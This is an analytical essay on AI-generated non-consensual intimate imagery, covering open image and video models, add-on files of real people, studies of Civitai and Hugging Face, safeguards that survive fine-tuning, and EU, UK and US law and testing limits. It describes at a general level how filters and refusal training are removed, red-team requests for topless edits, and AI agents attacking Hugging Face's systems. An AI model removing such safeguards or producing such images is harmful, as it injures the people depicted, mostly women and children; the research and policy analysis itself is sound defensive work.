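OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as an online service and kept the weights private. According to Kamachee and colleagues, OpenAI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data and blocked prompts that named celebrities or asked for explicit content. It also checked generated pictures, suspended suspicious accounts and kept fixing problems after the release. Other researchers later got some explicit pictures past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make fake intimate pictures of particular people.

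Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, along with a licence and a filter that blocked explicit pictures. Anyone who downloaded the model could switch off the filter by editing the code. Stability AI could not see what people did on their own computers, so it could do little to enforce the licence. Versions of Stable Diffusion became the main tools for making fake nudes.

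Stability AI had also trained Stable Diffusion on web pictures that included a lot of explicit material, so even a closed version might have been easier to misuse than DALL-E 2. Closed weights protect people only if the company uses its control. Grok, for example, produced millions of sexualised pictures. xAI could restrict Grok within weeks once it chose to, but nobody can restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers.

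### Fitting a model to one person

Early abuse of Stable Diffusion mostly targeted celebrities, whose faces the model could already reproduce. DreamBooth, a method released in September 2022, made it possible to target anyone with a few pictures online. It trains the model further on three to five photographs of a person and links her face to a chosen word. Prompts containing that word can then place her in any scene the model can generate.

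Copying a whole retrained model for every face would be cumbersome. A technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores only the change, in a small add-on file. For each table of weights W that it alters, it computes

W′ = W + BA

where training adjusts the small tables B and A and leaves W alone. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 16,000 numbers between them. Anyone with the original model can download the file and apply the change.

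Someone who downloads an add-on needs neither the photographs nor the skill required to make one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times, an average of about 430 downloads each. Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study, also titled *Deepfakes on Demand*, reports that 96% of the models targeted women and that an ordinary computer is enough to make one. The study examined names, descriptions and tags, so it shows what people offered and downloaded but not how many pictures they made.

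Ready-made add-ons that reproduce a specific person's face mainly endanger women with an online following, because someone has to want to share an add-on for that face. Someone who wants a fake of a classmate would probably have to train his own, but he has little reason to, since editing models now need only one photograph.

### Which open video models people use

By late 2025, video generators seemed to be following the same path. Kamachee and colleagues studied ten families of open video models, each with a model downloaded more than 10,000 times in a month from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They considered more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most offered no way to count models or videos, so they used six Reddit forums (three ordinary and three sexual), Civitai, and an archive of Civitai's files. They searched for each model by name and calculated its share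 of the sexual results and of the ordinary ones.

| Model | Reddit: sexual / ordinary | Shared models: sexual / ordinary | Civitai videos: sexual / ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 40.1% / 15.8% | 62.0% / 41.2% | 94.1% / 90.6% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 45.5% / 24.0% | 7.8% / 8.8% | No figures |
| HunyuanVideo | 6.0% / 8.7% | 15.9% / 23.7% | 4.9% / 3.3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 10.9% | 5.9% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 6.1% |

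Wan 2.x, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, accounts for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and ranks second to Stable Video Diffusion in Reddit's sexual forums. Its Civitai share mostly reflects general popularity, because it also accounts for 91% of the ordinary videos there. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that people use all four models disproportionately for sexual content, but the figures support this on every measure only for Wan 2.x. LTX-Video, for example, accounts for a disproportionately large share of the sexual models but almost none of the sexual results on Reddit.

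Search results are a crude measure because a post complaining about a model counts as much as one recommending it. A larger limitation is that the study uses all sexual content as a proxy for non-consensual content, so a video of an invented character counts the same as a fake of a real woman. The proxy is reasonable because making either video requires the same abilities, but a model that is especially good at animating an uploaded photograph could matter more for abuse than its share of all sexual videos suggests.

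### Reducing abuse without preventing all of it

Besides their comparison with piracy, Kamachee and colleagues give other reasons why developers and hosting sites can reduce abuse with imperfect barriers. Such barriers stop people from making abusive material by accident or on a whim, and keep the practice from becoming normal. They also make intent easier to prove, because someone who removes a safeguard cannot plausibly claim that the picture was a mistake. Early choices also matter because communities form around the first tools that work. LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the old one.

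Kamachee and colleagues' main example is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022 after filtering adult pictures out of the training data. On Civitai, they found 37,075 adult models derived from the first generation of Stable Diffusion but only 186 derived from the second. The number rose to 19,015 for a later model, SDXL, after Stability AI had apparently loosened its filtering.

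Most of that drop came from the second generation's unpopularity. The paper's ratios of adult to ordinary models imply about 75,700 ordinary models derived from the first generation and about 930 from the second. Adult models became about 200 times rarer, but ordinary ones also became about 80 times rarer. The adult share fell from roughly a third to a sixth, a real drop but far smaller than the one in the raw counts. Some users said they had abandoned the second generation because it couldn't make adult content, but others complained that it was bad at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. People could also keep using the first generation, so the filter may have moved abuse to an older model instead of reducing it.

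In May 2025, after pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. The policy would remove all 35,000 models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 banned models to Hugging Face. If the two counts cover roughly the same files, about six in seven did not reappear on Hugging Face, although some may survive in archives or private collections.

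Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. In 2025 its head of communications told Transformer (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*) that staff were always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked people to report it. The company removed some tools after press investigations, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that it still hosted many others in June 2026.

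A host cannot lawfully test a suspicious model file by generating child sexual abuse material with it. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) looks for ways to tell, without generating any images, whether someone fine-tuned a model on illegal pictures. A reliable method would let hosts check files before anyone reports them.

Developers could also test their models better before release. None of the ten video developers reported checking what their model could do after someone fine-tuned it on sexual material. Alibaba's technical report on Wan has one sentence about filtering such material from the training data, and the company did not answer the researchers' questions. Wan's popularity suggests either that the filter missed a lot or that users put back what it removed.

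One capable person can make an add-on that hundreds of others download, and a teenager doesn't need skill to use it. So although Kamachee and colleagues emphasize how unskilled many abusers are, barriers that only make fine-tuning harder will do little for victims unless hosts also stop add-ons from spreading.

### Requests to undress people on Hugging Face

Many people use open models without downloading them. Hugging Face, for example, offers Spaces, small web apps that let people use a model in the browser for free. The company hosting the app can still filter it, because the user doesn't control the server.

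For *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generation and had a language model read the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Only 3% showed evidence of checking outputs, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. The researchers then gave each of the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven models produced one.

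To find out what people ask for, the researchers also set up decoy editing Spaces that recorded each request and returned an error instead of a picture. They did not advertise the decoys as sexual. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A language model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked part of the sorting by hand.

About 73% of the requests (roughly 790) were sexual. Of these, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 6.7% of the sexual requests (some 50) targeted a minor. Celebrities and other recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests. The researchers could not tell how many of the remaining people were real rather than AI-generated.

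Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound for such tools because their decoys looked like ordinary editors. But the true share could be lower, since people who received an error may have reworded their request and tried again, and the researchers removed only duplicates. The figure is also a poor guide to image editing in general, because people who want a background removed can use ChatGPT or Gemini, while people whose requests those services refuse have a reason to look elsewhere.

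The result still matters for deciding what to block. If 61% of all requests to such a tool (83% of 73%) are abusive, even closing the tool would do less damage than leaving it unfiltered, as long as each abusive request does at least about two-thirds as much harm as losing one harmless edit. Blocking only the requests to undress people would prevent far fewer harmless edits. The true abusive share is lower if many of the pictures showed invented or consenting people, but it would have to be far lower to change the conclusion.

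Senator Margaret Wood Hassan described Hugging Face's response to the findings in a letter to its chief executive, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. According to the letter, which cites WIRED, the company acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of editing tools and was working on it. The company also said that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked what prevented this and whether the company had tried. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children also referred the case to the European Commission and two French authorities.

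The company's objection is plausible because outside developers write the apps and each may handle prompts differently. But a host can also test the apps. The project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype, announced on August 5, that automatically finds Spaces able to produce intimate fakes. Hugging Face could require a filter on those Spaces or remove them without reading every user's prompts. Bouchaud wants the company to do more, including prompt filtering and output scanning, according to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*.

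### Open language models

Publishing a language model's weights removes much the same safeguards as publishing an image model's. The Integrity Institute (2026), in a comment to the board that reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that users can strip the safeguards from open models by fine-tuning. Further training on examples of compliance can undo refusal training, because refusal training does not remove the underlying knowledge from the model. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, safeguards added after training failed much sooner than data filtering did.

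Open image models seem to do more visible damage than open language models. A better explanation than the weights themselves is how little else an abuser needs. To make a fake nude, he needs one photograph, and the resulting picture is itself the harm or very close to it. Someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and could fail or attract attention at each stage. A scammer with a fluent message still has to reach victims and collect their money.

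A sexual story about a classmate is an exception among texts, because it needs only her name. But anyone who can write could produce that story without a model, whereas few people could paint a convincing nude of her. The damage that open weights do therefore depends on what the model adds to a person's existing abilities and how many obstacles remain afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned similarly in 2024 when they compared intimate fakes with automated searches for software flaws. Later events have undermined their view that open models add little to the risk of such searches, because agents have broken into real systems and can carry out many of the remaining steps themselves.

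### The case for open image weights

Kamachee and colleagues do not want to ban open models, which they think are probably inevitable. Open weights spread power beyond a few companies and allow independent safety research. Much of what researchers know about image safeguards depends on open weights. Outsiders needed them to test whether erased concepts return and to retrain a filtered model on new pictures. Grebe and colleagues also used open editors to develop their protection for photographs.

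Downloadable models also have practical benefits for users. An artist can keep working when a company changes its rules or closes a product, as OpenAI did with Sora. Someone who edits family photographs at home doesn't have to send them to anyone. Adults can make consensual sexual pictures that a cautious company would refuse.

After AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, the company had to give up on proprietary models for its investigation in July 2026 and switched to a language model with open weights, Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« La leçon pratique pour les défenseurs »*. This is good evidence that defenders can need open language models, but much weaker evidence that they need open image editors, since investigating a break-in doesn't require producing images of people.

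The strongest argument against publishing weights is that publication is permanent. A company that discovers a weakness in its service can fix it for everyone that day, but a developer who discovers one in published weights can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it. Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion 2.0 this way, and many users declined to switch. Staged release is a compromise in which a developer first runs the model as a service, watches how people misuse it, and publishes the weights after fixing what it can. This costs money, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that small developers and academics would find it harder than large companies.

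Defenders of openness can reply that one more open model makes little difference when similar ones already exist. This argument is persuasive for a model no better than its predecessors, but much less so for one that makes more realistic fakes from fewer photographs. It also doesn't justify leaving out safeguards that barely affect ordinary users.

### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that a user cannot easily remove. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) start with the decoder, which expands the compressed result into pixels. They train it to produce a blank image when the compressed picture is unsafe and to expand harmless ones as usual. The filter is then part of the decoder's weights, so a user cannot remove it by deleting a line of code.

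A user could still fine-tune the weights, so Patronus rehearses that attack during training. The program makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it on unsafe pictures for several steps, and measures how much of the unsafe ability returns after each one. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In simplified form, training minimises

unsafe ability after simulated attacks − λ × quality on harmless prompts

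where λ sets how much weight harmless pictures get. The researchers do this for both the decoder and the denoising network, and the program adjusts the balance as it goes.

In reported tests, Patronus still blocked unsafe pictures after 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning, while Erased Stable Diffusion failed after about two steps and SafeGen after about ten. Kamachee and colleagues cite a different method that lasted up to 2,500 steps while still letting the model learn from harmless pictures. The step counts don't allow a fair ranking of these methods, because one step can involve more pictures or larger changes in one experiment than in another.

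Li and colleagues claim only that Patronus resists attacks within a given budget, and a patient attacker can exceed it. Only one person has to succeed, because that person can then upload the unlocked model for everyone else. A protection that takes a week to break delays abuse by only a week unless hosting sites remove the unlocked copies. Patronus also can't protect anyone from the unprotected models already in circulation, and, like a filter, it can't check for consent.

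### What would show that friction reduces abuse

Researchers could use Civitai's ban to test the argument. Users re-uploaded some of the banned models to Hugging Face, but apparently not most of them. Researchers could count new fakes of people whose models were re-uploaded and compare them with new fakes of people whose models were not. Users probably re-uploaded the most popular models, so the comparison should pair people who appeared in about as many fakes before the ban. If new fakes fell much further for the people whose models stayed offline, removal would have protected them. If they fell equally or not at all, abusers must have already had copies or found other tools.

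For private individuals, who rarely have such models, researchers could use the decoys to measure the effect of friction without generating any pictures. They would randomly show visitors either a plain editor or one that requires an account, asks whether the person in the photograph agreed, or warns that undressing someone is abuse. They would then count how many visitors in each group still ask to undress someone. Distinguishing a 60% rate from a 50% rate would take about 390 visitors per group, which is feasible because the original decoys drew more than 1,000 requests in a week.

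This would show how many people give up on one tool, but some of them would try another. Hugging Face could measure part of that movement by adding filters to its editing Spaces in random order over a few weeks and counting abusive requests everywhere on the platform:

net reduction = fall on filtered Spaces − rise on unfiltered Spaces

If granted requests fell by 10,000 a week on the filtered Spaces and rose by 4,000 on the others, the filters would have prevented at most 6,000 a week, since some users would have moved to other sites. Every Space would have a filter by the end of the test, so the comparison group would not go without one for long.

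Researchers can learn whether total abuse fell only by asking the people depicted. They could survey pupils before and after a major host adds filters, asking whether anyone had made a sexual fake of them, and ask the same questions in countries where pupils mostly use other tools. A fall in the first group alone would be good evidence that making tools harder to get reduces abuse, even if a determined person could still find every blocked tool somewhere else.

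## What the law requires and what testing it permits

A European Union ban on unfiltered undressing tools has applied since December 2, 2026, and anyone who offers such a tool there risks a fine. Most earlier laws on fake intimate pictures put duties on the people and platforms that spread them. Laws on chatbots focus more on the company that built the system and the person who uses it.

### Duties to the person depicted

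In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic AI-generated one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms must remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. They had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process.

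The Act puts no duty on a company that only makes the picture. It also covers only images of sexual acts and exposed intimate parts, so it would probably not cover a bikini picture like Jane Doe's. A bill called the DEFIANCE Act would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes or shares a sexual fake of them. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but nobody can sue under it unless the House of Representatives also passes it and it becomes law.

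Since February 2026, English law has also made it a crime to create an intimate picture of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to, even if nobody else ever sees it. "Intimate" includes breasts or buttocks covered only by underwear. In January 2026, ministers promised to ban the supply of tools designed to undress people in pictures.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so an add-on file trained for this purpose seems to count, while a general image model that could be misused might not. Ministers have to bring the offence into force separately, because it did not take effect when the Act became law.

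EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing intimate fakes, as Shultz, Heumann and colleagues point out in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026). They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, or about one in six of the Parliament's female members. They found live manipulated pictures of only eight members. Many of the others appeared in leftover search results or on pages that advertised undressing tools beside their portraits.

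### The EU's test for adequate safeguards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material to show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate CSAM. Neither ban was in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025. National governments and the Parliament each added a version during negotiations, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

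A company breaks the rules if it offers a system intended for this purpose. It also breaks them if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", unless the company has built in "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". These safeguards must "reliably prevent that generation or manipulation, taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse", and "correct observed or reported misuse".

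The regulation's preamble lists safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Under the preamble, these are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output. "Sufficiently reduce" is a weaker standard than "reliably prevent", but a preamble can only help a court interpret a law, not override it. It is therefore unclear whether a filter that stops 99% of abusive requests would comply.

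*AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, suggests that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

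Some cases look easy even without guidelines. AI Forensics asked nine open editing models in plain words for a topless version of a picture, and seven produced one. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU as an unfiltered web app would seem to fail the test, because users can get these images by typing a sentence, which is not a technical modification.

Downloaded models are harder to judge. A user could switch off Stable Diffusion's filter by editing the code, and the regulation does not define how much editing is "significant". Its preamble does take into account how a developer released a system, including as open source. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that someone who strips the safeguards from an open model counts as the maker of a new system and is liable for it. This addresses AlgorithmWatch's warning that holding open-source developers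 liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple free research. But nobody can be fined if the person who removed the safeguards is anonymous, as may happen.

The ban also leaves out many of the pictures that made Grok notorious, because it covers exposed breasts and buttocks but not partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Maddie's picture in dental floss might fall under it, but many ordinary bikini pictures would not. Silvia Semenzin, who studies digital violence, gives the example of AI-generated pictures that show Muslim women without their hijabs. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that some women may experience these as a serious violation, although they are not sexually explicit.

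The ban fits the harm well in another respect. It has no exception for pictures labelled as fake, so it protects the person depicted even when nobody believes the picture is real. It also requires companies that offer tools for making intimate pictures to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown, and a box ticked by the uploader may not be enough.

Private users are mostly outside the AI Act, so national criminal law has to deal with them. According to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026), an EU directive will make it a crime in every member state from 2027 to produce such a picture and make it public. The directive would not cover someone who makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it private, though some countries may punish that too.

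The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. An undressing site with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €140,000. National authorities can also take its product off the market (Euronews, 2026), which may be the more serious threat.

### Duties over generated text

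People who sue over a chatbot's effect on its user often rely on product liability. They must typically show that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. Adam Raine's parents make such claims against OpenAI.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her teenage son's suicide. In an important early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused his death.

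In many American states, product liability law protects injured bystanders as well as users. For instance, a pedestrian hit by a car with defective brakes can sue. The Connecticut woman whose son killed her was a bystander in the same sense, although her estate still has to show that ChatGPT contributed to her death.

Newer statutes protect young users directly. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. For users a company knows to be minors, the law requires break reminders. It also imposes a single duty covering both images and text, which is to take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures for these minors or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

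Third parties can sue for defamation when a chatbot makes false statements about them, but they have to prove more than falsity. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI, a Georgia court held that a reasonable reader in the position of the journalist who received the chatbot's reply would not have taken it as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors. The court also found no proof that OpenAI was at fault or that Walters had suffered damage. A claimant whose employer believed the false statement and fired him would have a stronger case.

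People can also complain under European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about the false murder claim relied on this rule, and he did not need to prove that anyone had believed the claim.

### Kind of output or kind of injury

| Rule | Who owes the duty | Whom it protects | Output covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Publishers and platforms | The person depicted | Pictures and video |
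| EU ban on intimate fakes | Companies that offer the system, and professional users | The person depicted | Realistic images, video and audio |
| California's chatbot law | Chatbot companies | Users, especially minors | Text and sexual pictures |
| Product liability | Whoever makes or sells the product | Users and often bystanders | Any, if a court accepts that the system is a product |
| Defamation | Whoever publishes a false claim | The person it concerns | Any |
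| Data protection | Whoever handles personal data | The person it describes | Any |

The newest sexual-image laws distinguish between kinds of output. The EU ban covers a realistic nude of a named classmate but not a sexual story about her, even if the story humiliates her just as badly. Older, more general laws apply according to the injury, so a forged photograph and a false paragraph can both be defamatory, and both can misuse personal data.

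Some new laws cover both text and images. The Crime and Policing Act created an offence of developing or offering AI chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026 intimate image abuse and AI risks*. The EU requires machine-readable marks on generated text, pictures, video and audio, but a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply exempts texts shorter than 200 tokens.

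The law as a whole only partly supports the view that image-model safety is a separate problem. Legislators wrote special rules for one injury that images are especially effective at causing, and left most other harms to rules that apply to any output.

### Official action over Grok

Governments reacted to Grok within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it in January 2026. That month Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X, as did the European Commission under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Ireland's data protection authority opened its own investigation in February.

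The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of new features before launching them, so X's "Edit Image" button is a good test of that duty. Seck and Maier note that the Act applies only when someone shares material on a platform. The @Grok account's public replies meet that condition, but pictures that stayed private in the app do not.

Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI-enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* describes a joint statement from February in which 61 privacy authorities called for strong safeguards and quick removal. The authorities reminded companies of existing law, but the statement could not impose a penalty. The article also reports that a Dutch newspaper testing an updated Grok that month took seconds to make a video of the Dutch parliament giving Nazi salutes. Such fakes can defame the people shown, but bans on intimate pictures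 do not cover them.

Canada's investigation led to a commitment to have Grok's safeguards independently audited every year. The privacy commissioner relied on a general privacy law that applies even when an image contains no nudity, so he could examine bikini pictures that narrower laws might miss. But that law doesn't let him fine a company, and he would have to ask a court for a binding order.

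In the United States, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter in January demanding that it stop producing such material. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November, and neither case has reached a final judgment. xAI introduced its restrictions on January 14, soon after the first blocks and investigations, which suggests that official pressure helped. The company was also facing very bad publicity, so it is unclear how much the authorities contributed.

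The EU ban gives regulators a more direct tool. The European Commission's AI Office has the main authority over AI systems built into very large platforms, such as Grok on X. National regulators handle most small undressing sites. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed an authority when the ban began, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

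Agora Digitale Transformation, the German think tank behind *Targeted and Ignored*, found that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still reachable that day. This first-day count provides a baseline for measuring enforcement but doesn't show that enforcement failed. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about undressing apps on their services. Regulators may find it easier to enforce the rules against app stores and search engines than against site operators outside Europe.

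### When the test itself may be a crime

Developers can test whether a chatbot will write a threatening letter by asking for one, reading it and deleting it, but they can't safely use the same method to test whether an image model will produce CSAM.

US federal law treats a generated picture as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a photograph of a real child in a sexual act, or if someone altered it to show an identifiable child in such an act. Another statute covers obscene pictures of invented children. Neither law has a general exception for a company testing its safeguards. A narrow defence covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys or reports them, but it is poorly suited to a test designed to make thousands of attempts.

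In 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed on constitutional grounds a charge of possessing obscene generated images at home, and prosecutors appealed. Even if the ruling stands, it may not protect a company whose staff produce and share such images at work. Prosecutors may never charge a careful safety team, but few companies would want to rely on prosecutors' restraint.

British law created the same difficulty. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers risked committing an offence even if they produced an illegal image inadvertently. The Crime and Policing Act now lets ministers authorise testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* gives the example of allowing an organisation to possess an image generator to test the generator's capabilities. In *New law to tackle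 AI child abuse images at source*, the government names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

The defence also covers tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, according to Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. But the Act does not itself authorise any company or charity to test. Ministers must first make regulations that set out who may test and how. Authorisation also does not require anyone to test, so a developer that does not want to know what its model can do could still avoid testing.

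EU law requires companies to have safeguards that demonstrably work, but it does not ensure that they can legally run the tests needed to prove it. The preamble to the new bans allows testing for CSAM where national law recognises a defence for it. A company may therefore be able to run a test in one member state that would be a crime in another, even though the same duty applies in both.

Intimate pictures of adults pose less of this problem because adults, unlike children, can consent to take part in tests. A developer can upload photographs of consenting volunteers, ask the model for nudes and count how many it produces.

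### Lawful stand-ins

Developers can test parts of the system without authorisation. They can run abusive prompts through a request filter with the image generator disconnected. They can check separately whether a model draws clothed children and whether it draws nude adults. They can also replace the illegal content with something harmless, as Creţu and colleagues did with glasses.

These tests can give a developer good reason not to rely on a safeguard alone, for example if a filter misses 200 of 1,000 abusive prompts or a model easily combines children with things it learned from pictures of adults. Good results are harder to interpret. A filter that misses 10 prompts in 10,000 may lead to ten abusive pictures or none, depending on what the model generates from those prompts.

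A stand-in also can't show how well an output filter recognises new abuse images from the developer's own generator. A test on uploads, like the one OpenAI ran on its classifier, can't show this either.

### Testing for weapons knowledge

Tests of dangerous text also have limits, but those limits usually start after the model has answered. A company can ask a language model how to make a pathogen spread more easily and have an expert grade the reply. Generating that reply for a safety test is generally not a crime under US law. The company may keep the questions and answers secret so that nobody learns the method from the test.

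Nuclear weapons are an exception because US law restricts much of the design information even if a private person works it out independently. Company staff may lack the clearance to know whether an answer is right. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in early tests in 2025.

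Testers can't lawfully build a biological weapon to check a model's instructions, so a grader has to judge whether the instructions would work. This leaves uncertainty about how much the model would help an attacker. With CSAM, even whether the model can produce the material may be uncertain, because the output is itself illegal and testers may not be allowed to generate it at all.

This difference also depends more on the content than on whether the output is text or a picture. An infographic about a pathogen raises much the same testing questions as a paragraph about it. Text can also be illegal to possess. Britain bans "paedophile manuals", advice on sexually abusing children, and Canada's definition of child pornography includes some written material. A tester who asks a chatbot for such text may need legal protection too.

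### What enforcement and authorised tests would need to show

Shultz and colleagues argue that the EU should measure success by prevention, not by the number of pictures removed. For images of adults, regulators could measure prevention by testing the most popular editing services each month with a fixed set of requests, including the services that customers of closed sites are likely to try next. They could upload photographs of consenting volunteers and ask for nudes. The requests should also include bikini edits, hidden instructions and repeated small changes, and regulators should report legal and illegal results separately.

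The number of attempts matters. If n attempts produce no abusive picture, the highest failure rate r that still fits the result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r is roughly 3 / n

A run of 100 attempts without a failure is still consistent with a failure rate of 3%, which a persistent abuser could exploit within an evening. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure.

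Authorised CSAM tests would need similar numbers, so testers should have a classifier sort the pictures first to limit how many a person has to see. People would still need to review a random sample of the pictures the classifier marks as safe, or the test would count its mistakes as safe results. For open models, testers should repeat the attempts after fine-tuning and record how much work it took to undo the safeguards.

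Authorised testers could also check which harmless stand-ins predict the results of the real test. They could measure how often each of 20 models produces a child with glasses and how often it produces illegal material under the same conditions. If the models that did worst on the glasses test also did worst on the real one, developers without authorisation could use the glasses test to compare their models. If the rankings differed, a good score on the glasses test would not justify releasing a model.
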